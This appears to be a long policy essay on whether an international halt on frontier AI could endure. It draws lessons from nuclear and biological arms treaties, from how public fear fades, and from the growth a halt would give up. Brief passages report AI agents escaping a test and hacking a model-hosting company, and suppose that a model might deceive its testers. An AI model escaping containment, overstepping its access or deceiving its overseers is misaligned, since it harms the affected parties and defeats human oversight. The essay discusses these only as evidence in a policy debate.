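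The White House counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than thirty meetings, but this pressure failed, whereas the pressure over Krasnoyarsk had worked. Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, a few months before the public accusation, and after that no large agreement was on offer that Putin wanted enough to give up a missile. A truck-mounted missile was also far easier to deny than a very large radar.

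The United States also wanted to leave the INF treaty because it did not bind China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China joined. When Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that he planned to withdraw, he cited both Russia's cheating and China's freedom to build the banned missiles. In December the administration gave Russia sixty days to comply. Talks in Geneva failed in January, and the United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States would not stay in a treaty that Russia deliberately violated, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

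Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States test-fired a land-based cruise missile over a range the treaty had banned, using a naval missile and a naval launcher moved to land. It is hard to say how much Russia's breach and China's arsenal each contributed to the withdrawal, since the breach made leaving easy to defend to allies and the arsenal made it militarily useful. Either might have been enough for Trump, though Obama had stayed in the treaty despite both.

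After the INF Treaty ended, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy the missiles the treaty had banned in any region unless the United States deployed them there first. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for medium-range missiles to the Philippines, and that November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

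### New START, 2011 to 2026

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, to make it harder to rearm quickly using spare launchers. Each side could make eighteen short-notice inspections a year.

New START ran for ten years, to February 2021, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that covered all Russian warheads and included China, but China declined. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Putin offered a one-year extension without conditions and Washington turned it down. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and accepted the full five years. The two governments completed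 the extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline. If the treaty had been due to expire three weeks earlier, it might well have lapsed.

New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic pause that began in March 2020. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Neither demand was about anything the United States had done under the treaty.

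Without inspectors, the United States became less confident about Russia's warhead numbers. The State Department had already warned that it might lose the ability to verify the warhead limit, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* explains. In January 2025 the department reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded that limit during parts of 2024, though it was confident there had been no large-scale breach. Any excess would have mattered little militarily, since both countries have far more warheads than they need to destroy each other.

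The parties had already used New START's one extension, so a formal renewal in 2026 would have required a new treaty and the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for another year. Trump first called this a good idea, but in January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). He never formally answered Putin. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that there was talk of an informal six-month arrangement, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press (2026).

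American officials said they wanted something different mainly because New START covered neither Russia's short-range nuclear weapons nor China, which the Pentagon expects may have over 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. According to Liang, China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first.

No treaty has replaced New START. The United States proposed working groups and launch notifications among the five recognised nuclear powers, but the five had not agreed to these by May 2026, and in July China tested a submarine-launched missile with little warning to Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'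 from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration contained no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five powers' formal dialogue, begun in 2010, has produced no limits.

In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the same morning, Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do.

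### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its twenty-five-year term

The NPT's initial term was twenty-five years, as long as the halt that some advocates want. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty of unlimited length, but Italy, West Germany and other countries that could have built nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them forever while five powers kept theirs. As a compromise, a conference would decide by majority at the end of the initial term whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

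That conference met in New York in April and May 1995, and on 11 May it extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The countries without nuclear weapons would never again have as much leverage, and in return for the extension they got a stronger review process, a promise to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

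The extension conference came at a lucky time. The Cold War had just ended, France and China had joined the treaty in 1992, and South Africa had dismantled its own bombs. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory. In a worse decade, the conference might have extended the treaty only for a short fixed period, with more bargaining to follow.

The promises of 1995 have mostly not been kept. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been created. The five-yearly review conference ended without agreement in 2015 because of a dispute over that zone. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement because of wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

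The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row to fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats said the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argued that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, described continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful nuclear energy.

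Viet's word may be too strong. Review conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a closing document but cannot end the treaty. Members kept stating their support for the NPT throughout the four weeks, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving.

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would gain nothing by leaving. They have no weapons programme, or an ally protects them, or they fear that a neighbour would follow. The five recognised nuclear powers gain the most from staying, because the treaty keeps others from catching up and requires the five only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Breaches have sometimes been hard to detect. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for years without finding its secret programme, which came to light only after its defeat in 1991. In response, governments gave inspectors wider powers.

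### How the Biological Weapons Convention outlived a Soviet programme

Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that such weapons could give poorer states a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. It had no inspectors, so a member that suspected another of breaking the ban could at most complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

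The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made drugs and vaccines and gave cover to weapons research. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ban in 1980, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the accusation had no result.

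Better evidence came from people inside the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev, partly to avoid damaging him or the other negotiations then under way. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He visited their old sites in December 1991, saw they were derelict, and left for the United States the next year.

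Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's laboratories. The visits gradually stopped within a few years, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Finke notes that Washington still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, while Russia still alleges that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine broke the ban.

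So the convention stayed in force for reasons that had little to do with compliance. The Soviet government gained more by cheating inside the treaty than it could have gained by leaving, because leaving would have drawn attention to its weapons programme. Western governments could deter a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, so they did not need to build germ weapons in reply even when they learned of the breach.

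### The five cases compared

| Treaty | Who gained from leaving | Could others see a breach? | What a new government inherited | Was the banned thing still wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | The United States, which could then build defences against small arsenals | Yes, by satellite | Bush: a treaty with a state that no longer existed, and a law in favour of missile defence | Yes, more than in 1972 |
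| INF | The United States, against China; Russia had already gained by cheating | Partly; American intelligence saw the tests but was slow to publish evidence | Trump: an accusation three years old, with no remedy in sight | Yes, by both |
| New START | Neither clearly; both became free to add warheads | Yes, until inspections stopped in 2020 | Biden: sixteen days; Trump: a treaty with a year left and no inspections | Yes; both were modernising their forces |
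| Non-Proliferation | Very few members | Sometimes late, as in Iraq | Usually no weapons programme to revive | By a handful of states |
| Biological Weapons | Nobody; cheats did better by staying | Hardly, before the 1989 defection | Yeltsin: an illegal programme he had not started | By the Soviet military, and by few others |

Members broke all five treaties, and the two bans survived breaches at least as serious as those that damaged the other three, so a breach did not decide whether a treaty lasted. The clearest difference, shown in the last column, is that the three treaties that ended restricted things their main parties still wanted, while most members of the two bans had no use for the banned weapon. This comparison is nearly circular, since a government that leaves a treaty usually does so to get what the treaty forbids. But in the ABM case the desire came before the withdrawal,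 because American interest in missile defence had revived by the time of the Rumsfeld report, less than four years before the treaty ended.

Countries outside the treaties played a part in all three endings. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of North Korea, Iran and terrorists, and the INF Treaty partly because of China. Trump also gave China as his reason for wanting a different agreement from New START, and Russia had demanded the inclusion of Britain and France. A two-party limit was acceptable while each party was the other's only serious rival, which was no longer true after 1991.

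### Which of these conditions a halt on AI would share

China's absence did most to weaken the INF and New START treaties, and a halt led by the United States and China would at least avoid that problem. But another country could weaken the halt by staying out. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between only the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold off the next developer for perhaps a couple of years.

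A halt would resemble the ABM Treaty much more than the Biological Weapons Convention in that states would still want what it banned. Frontier AI has military uses, and companies earn large sums from it. The NPT is also a poor model, because its most powerful members kept the weapons they forbade to others, whereas a halt would place the greatest burden on the two countries with the most to gain by breaking it.

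Leaving an AI halt would also have effects sooner than leaving the ABM Treaty did. Bush could leave that treaty without provoking a crisis because everyone knew that an effective missile shield was many years off, if it ever came. Finke puts the American lead in AI at about seven months. A government that announced it was resuming training would give its rival a strong reason to start the same day. That might deter the first government from leaving, since it could not expect to be the only one training, but it would also mean that a single departure ended the halt. This happened with the INF Treaty, where Russia's offer of a partial moratorium persuaded nobody in NATO.

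How easily a breach could be detected depends on which part of the halt a government breaks. A data centre full of chips would be relatively easy to spot because, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, it is large and cannot move, and it also draws a lot of power. Research on better algorithms is more like Biopreparat, because a small group can do it inside an institution with a legitimate purpose, and the best evidence may come from someone who leaves. A third kind of breach, similar to the 9M729 tests, would be for a developer to carry out several training runs that each stay within the cap and then combine the results. The MIRI draft would try to prevent this by monitoring runs well below its main limit and restricting research on distributed training. If a monitoring body could prove such a breach only with secret intelligence, it would have the same problem as the United States from 2013 to 2018,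 which was sure of its case but could not show others the evidence.

A later president would inherit a working AI industry. Although the INF Treaty's parties destroyed the missiles it banned, the United States had a substitute ready to test within weeks of leaving, because the treaty had never covered its naval missiles. Under the MIRI draft, the chips would stay in monitored buildings running existing models, so a government that wanted to resume training would already have the hardware, the power supply and many of the engineers. New START's negotiators limited spare launchers to make this kind of quick return harder. An equivalent limit for AI would cap the number of chips, including those that companies use only to run today's models, and would cost the economy much more than idle missile silos did.

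Some conditions are more hopeful. Krasnoyarsk shows that a government can reverse a breach when it wants another agreement badly enough, and the United States and China can bargain over trade, technology and Taiwan as well as AI, though disputes over these could just as easily undermine a halt, as the war in Ukraine undermined New START. If advocates of a halt are right about superintelligence, those who break it may be among the victims, which would give them a reason to comply. Nixon's advisers could give up germ weapons partly because the weapons seemed of little use to the United States. But the Soviet government kept its germ weapons programme going for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens.

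## How perceptions of danger shift over a generation

Governments would have reason to keep a halt only while they believed superintelligence threatened them as well as their rivals. They would have to hold that belief for decades, and if all went well, nothing would happen to confirm it.

### A halt that works leaves nothing to see

The first nuclear arms treaties came after Hiroshima, so everyone knew what they were meant to prevent. States would have to agree on an AI halt before anyone had built the systems it banned, and if the halt worked, there would never be a disaster to point to.

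Successful prevention can make a danger look exaggerated, an effect often called the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term in 1981 for a slightly different problem, that a measure can save many lives in a population while offering little to each person who takes part. The usual example of the newer sense is the millennium bug. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing programs that stored years as two digits, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been invented.

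A small calculation shows the mistake. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and that if it is, continued development would cause a disaster in 10 percent of years. If development went on and ten years passed quietly, the voter should become less worried:

(0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5) = 26%

If a voter counts twenty-five quiet years as evidence of safety, their estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous falls from 50 percent to 7 percent. But under a halt that holds, those years would be quiet whether or not AI was dangerous, so the voter has learned nothing about the danger and should still think 50 percent. A voter who forgets about the halt, or doubts that it does anything, will lower their estimate to 7 percent anyway.

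Some loss of fear would be justified if alignment research made real progress. But most voters could not easily tell whether they were less afraid because researchers had solved part of the problem or because time had passed.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem can fade while the problem remains. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are at first confident of solving it. They lose enthusiasm as they learn what a solution would cost, and their attention moves to something newer. Downs thought this was most likely when few people suffered from the problem directly, when its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and when it no longer made exciting news. A halt fits this well, because nobody would be suffering from superintelligence,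 companies and their customers would want better AI, and journalists rarely report that a ban is still working. However, Downs added that agencies founded at the peak of concern often outlast it, and later critics thought he had underestimated how long interest can be sustained.

### How fast concern has faded in other cases

Flood insurance is one of the few cases in which someone has measured how concern about a danger fades. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked policies in American communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. The federal government sets the premiums, which do not rise after a flood, and homeowners can look up their risk on public maps, so a jump in purchases mostly reflects a change in what people believe. Policies per person rose 8 percent in the year of a flood and were 9 percent above their old level a year later. They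 then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from the level before the flood. Policies rose and fell the same way after another flood.

He could not determine how much of the decline in insurance came from homeowners forgetting the flood and how much from newcomers who never saw it replacing them. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed near its higher level in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. But counties with many arrivals did not differ significantly from counties with few. A country replaces its voters much more slowly than a growing town replaces its residents, so if newcomers cause most of the decline, concern about AI could last well beyond nine years. If forgetting causes it, much of the alarm that produced the halt might be gone within the first decade.

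Nuclear war is a different case, because people seem to still fear it but to have stopped acting on that fear. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Two years later the pollsters Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported that nearly four in ten Americans thought an all-out nuclear war was likely within ten years. Long after the Cold War, YouGov found that 70 percent of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 percent included nuclear war among the likeliest causes of human extinction. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the answers give little sign that Americans have stopped fearing nuclear war. Yet when New START expired in February 2026, no crowd like the one in 1982 gathered. People can keep telling pollsters that a danger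 worries them long after it has stopped affecting how they vote.

### Who would remember the beginning

Even if nobody forgot why the halt began, the electorate would change. If a halt began in 2027, only people aged 43 or older in 2052 would have been adults at its start. A life table, which follows 100,000 hypothetical babies through current death rates, gives their share of the adult population. At recent American rates, about 99,000 of the babies reach 18 and live another 60.2 years on average, a total of 5.96 million years of adult life. About 95,000 reach 43 and live another 37.2 years, a total of 3.53 million. If births hold steady and we ignore migration, these totals are proportional to the number of people above each age, so 59 percent of adults in 2052 (3.53/5.96) would have been adults when the halt began.

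| Years into the halt | Share of adults who were adults at the start | Age at the start of an official who is now 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 50 |
| 20 | 67% | 40 |
| 25 | 59% | 35 |
| 30 | 51% | 30 |

If 70 percent of the first generation worried about superintelligence for the rest of their lives, and only 35 percent of those who grew up later did, 56 percent of adults would still be worried after twenty-five years. Older people vote more, so the share among voters would be nearer 65 percent. Support for a halt would therefore weaken only gradually as younger voters replaced older ones.

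The change in government would be sharper. If senior officials are between 45 and 70 years old, those serving in 2052 would have been between 20 and 45 in 2027. Hardly any would have read the intelligence, heard the private arguments or negotiated the text. They would inherit the halt as an existing rule, as Bush inherited the ABM Treaty.

### When the rival looks worse than the weapon

Governments can also abandon a ban on something they still consider terrible if they come to fear a neighbour more. In 2025 this happened to the Mine Ban Treaty. On 18 March the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Lithuania's parliament approved withdrawal in May with no votes against, and Finland's later did so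 by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Withdrawal required six months' notice, and all five were out by February 2026.

These decisions were a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not the result of forgetting or a new generation. Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, and Finland had finished destroying about a million mines in 2015. Mines were still killing and injuring thousands of people a year around the world. The withdrawing governments did not argue that mines had become harmless, and they promised to go on protecting civilians.

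Mines are useful to a defender who accepts their drawbacks, and they don't endanger the army that lays them. A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger its builder too. If leaders still believed that nobody could control superintelligence, discovering a rival's secret project would give them a reason to stop it, but not to build their own. If they had come to see AI as just a very powerful weapon, the same discovery would give them a reason to race. Fading fear of AI would therefore make a halt much more vulnerable to a sudden rise in fear of China or the United States. Fear of another country can rise very fast. For example, Finnish support for joining NATO went from roughly a quarter to about three quarters in the first months of 2022.

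### What the public thinks about AI in 2026

Americans are more worried about AI than they were a few years ago. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one.

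Fear of extinction has been less steady. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) found that 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov's figure was 43 percent by November, and YouGov (2025) put it at 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. The size of the dip is uncertain because YouGov recruits volunteers and its smaller polls have margins of about four points. But it looks like a small version of Downs's cycle, and it occurred while AI was improving quickly and no halt was hiding the danger.

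The events of September 2026 provided a rough test of how public opinion responds to alarming news about AI. Company leaders called for a slowdown, OpenAI's escaped agents were in the news, and an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in the poll that ended on 20 September. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but the rise was within the margin of error. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

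Answers to questions about risk may have shifted more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from the same days, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in Britain. Many Americans had probably made up their minds about AI in general before the warnings, but the warnings may have changed how serious they thought the worst outcomes were.

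Even at a peak of alarm, most of the public wants something milder than a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent chose the option closest to a halt, which was to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

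Two other findings bear on how long support might last. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. People with the first worry already think of AI as a weapon, so they may be easier to persuade that their own side should have the best one. Concern is also becoming partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. On Pew's broader question, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was only seven points.

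Nearly all of this polling covers Americans, but a halt would depend just as much on what officials in Beijing believe. American opinion could also change quickly. In a discussion at The Argument, an online magazine, analysts recalled that polling had not shown how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. One of them worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

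### What could keep the belief alive

People would still use today's AI systems during a halt, and those systems would still cause trouble, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gallagher found that homeowners bought as much insurance after less costly floods as after costlier ones, so modest incidents might sustain concern if one happened every few years. But communities that weren't flooded but shared a television market with a flooded area responded only a third as strongly, and the effect lasted six years, so an incident in another country might raise less concern.

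An accident with an old system would renew fear of stronger ones only if investigators published what went wrong and the public saw why a stronger system would be more dangerous. Meanwhile, engineers would spend decades making the permitted systems more reliable, and a government could cite this as proof that people had learned to manage AI. So far, heavy use does not seem to remove the fear. In the YouGov poll that covered nuclear weapons, 63 percent of people who often used AI were at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used it. This may be because frequent users had followed the subject more closely.

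Researchers could also demonstrate dangers in controlled experiments, for example by showing that a permitted model deceives its testers. The agreement would have to allow such experiments, and laboratories in both countries would have to be able to repeat them. Sceptics would say that the testers had set the model up to misbehave. The harder problem is that researchers could use only models below the cap, so they would have to argue that superintelligence would behave the same way without being able to show it.

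Regular scientific reports are a third possibility, and a body that could write them already exists. Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement* that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Flood maps are a discouraging precedent for persuading the public this way. Gallagher (2014) observed that homeowners discounted old floods even though the maps summarised the risk, and Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no insurance. Officials may take more notice, especially if the treaty makes them respond. The parties to the Montreal Protocol must review the science at least every four years and can tighten their controls in response. An AI panel would need a similar role, with leading members from both the United States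 and China, and enough independence to report any fall in the danger.

Inertia may help more than any of these. Flood insurance lapses unless the homeowner pays again each year, whereas a treaty without an end date continues to bind a government until it decides to leave. Gallagher thought automatic renewal could keep insurance purchases at the level they reach after a flood. Governments also tend to create agencies while public concern is high or soon afterwards, so the founders of a halt would have a few years to give its inspectors a secure budget and staff. But inertia best protects commitments that require governments to give up little, and a halt would require them to give up a lot. The Mine Ban Treaty held through the first three years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but then five members left within months of one another.

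Anyone watching for the belief to fade could start from these figures:

| Question | Level in 2026 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is safe AI or a lead over other countries more important? (Reuters) | 73% safety, 23% lead | More people choose the lead |
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% concerned | Several falls in a row with the same wording |
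| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (YouGov) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | One side stops caring |

Pollsters should also compare age groups. If people who grew up during the halt worry much less than their parents, support will keep falling as younger people replace older ones, even if nobody changes their mind. Governments might show signs of weakening support earlier than voters, by sending junior officials to review conferences or leaving posts at the monitoring body vacant. Their speeches would matter too, because a government that defends the halt only as a way to hold back its rival will have little reason to stay in it once it suspects the rival of cheating.

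## Economic gains given up and the pressure they create

A halt gives up the extra growth that more capable AI would have brought, and this loss increases with every year the halt lasts. Even people who still feared superintelligence could decide that avoiding it was not worth the lost growth.

### How lost growth adds up

If a halt lowers yearly growth by g, then after T years an economy that had gone on developing AI would be larger than the halted one by about

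(1 + g)^T − 1

If a halt lowered annual growth by one percentage point, incomes without it would be only 5 percent higher after five years, but 22 percent higher after twenty and 35 percent higher after thirty. If it lowered growth by three points, the gap would be 81 percent after twenty years and 143 percent after thirty. People living under the halt would then have about two-fifths of the income they could have had.

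A published forecast gives a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, or 3.5 percent if AI advanced very rapidly. The extra percentage point a year would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

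Voters would not see most of these lost gains. At 2 percent annual growth, a country under a halt would still be 49 percent richer after twenty years, and its people could not see how much richer it would otherwise have been unless a country outside the agreement had pulled ahead. The losses would also be smallest in the early years and largest after the leaders who set up the halt had left office.

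### How much growth AI might add

Forecasters' estimates of AI's effect on yearly economic growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026).

The best-known sceptic is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates the gains from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on each. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output that a given amount of labour and equipment produces) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his figure in June 2026 was about 0.55 percent, equivalent to 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. He expects companies to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term. Speaking just as the acceleration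 that alarmed Amodei was beginning, he said that huge gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and doubted that it was near.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, shows that other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and reached much higher results. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, covers the whole range with three scenarios for 2030, without saying how likely each is. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one.

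The table extends several of these estimates over the length of a halt. The forecasts cover five to twenty-five years, so the later figures only illustrate what would happen if the pace continued.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year | Gap after 20 years | Gap after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 to 0.15 points | 2–3% | 3–5% |
| OECD | about 0.5 points | 10% | 16% |
| Economists surveyed, if AI advances rapidly | 1 point | 22% | 35% |
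| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 35% | 56% |
| Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, at its 2030 pace | 3.4 points | 95% | 173% |

If Acemoglu is right, a halt would cost so little that economic pressure could hardly end it. But voters may expect larger gains than he does. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the median answers implied a gain close to the substantial scenario. A government that proposed a halt would therefore be asking many people to give up gains they already expect.

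### What people would keep during a halt

These figures overstate the cost of a halt, because most of them compare AI with no AI, but people would go on using existing systems. A calculation in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) helps to separate the gains from existing models from those that depend on better ones. It starts from an 81 percent gain in productivity on suitable tasks and assumes that better models cut the time each task takes by a further 8 percent a year, so the gain reaches 175 percent halfway through a decade. Multiplying this by the share of tasks that AI can do (19.9 percent) and by labour's share of costs (57 percent) gives a gain of about 20 percent for the whole economy. If models stopped improving at the start and the gain stayed at 81 percent, the same multiplication would give about 9 percent. By this reckoning, a halt would sacrifice a little over half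 of the decade's gains.

Existing AI also has a lot of room to spread. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI was affecting tasks that make up about 14 percent of work, but that people used it for only about a tenth of that work. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity was still small. Shenk notes that electrification took forty years and computerisation twenty. If AI spread at a similar speed, the first decade or two of a halt might still bring respectable growth.

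How much of AI's economic gain people would keep under a halt depends on how powerful AI would otherwise have become. A rough estimate of the gain is the share of work that AI affects, times the share of that work for which people use it, times the time it saves. If the share of work affected and the time saved stayed at their mid-2026 levels while use spread as fast as in each scenario, people would keep a little over a third of the gain in the substantial scenario and about a sixth in the extreme one. These fractions are probably too low, since the 14 percent comes from late-2025 data on how people used AI. Still, people would give up the most if AI were about to become very powerful, which is also when it would be most dangerous.

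Existing AI would also get cheaper as companies moved chips from training to running models and competed for customers. But prices would fall more slowly than without a halt, because the MIRI draft would limit chip and algorithm research.

### A break-even test

A halt is worth its cost if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value people place on small risks to their lives. If preventing one death is worth about $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Losing one percentage point of annual growth for twenty years would cost about 2.2 years of income in total. A halt with that effect would be worth its cost if it lowered each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.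 If it reduced annual growth by three points, it would have to lower that chance by about 7 percentage points.

This rule treats an extra dollar as equally valuable however rich people become. Jones (2023) dropped that assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* and asked what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. His answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is about 1, people would accept a 35 percent risk of extinction. At 2 they would accept 4.9 percent, and at 3 they would accept 1.9 percent.

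Jones compared using AI now with never using it. His model can also handle a halt in which growth stays at 2 percent for twenty-five years and then rises to 10 percent, with no danger left. Going ahead immediately is better only if

(1 − δ) × (welfare with AI now) > (welfare with AI after the halt)

where δ is the risk of extinction from going ahead. When γ is 2, the model puts welfare at 341.7 with AI now and 331.1 with AI after the halt. The two sides are equal when δ is 1 − 331.1/341.7, or 3.1 percent. The other rows follow in the same way:

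| γ | AI now or never | AI now or after 25 years | Now or never, if AI also halves death rates | Now or after 25 years, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 14% | 57% | 22% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.1% | 29% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 27% | 11% |

Each percentage is the highest risk worth taking by going ahead now. Each percentage point of danger remaining after the halt would raise the figures for a twenty-five-year halt by about 0.6 points.

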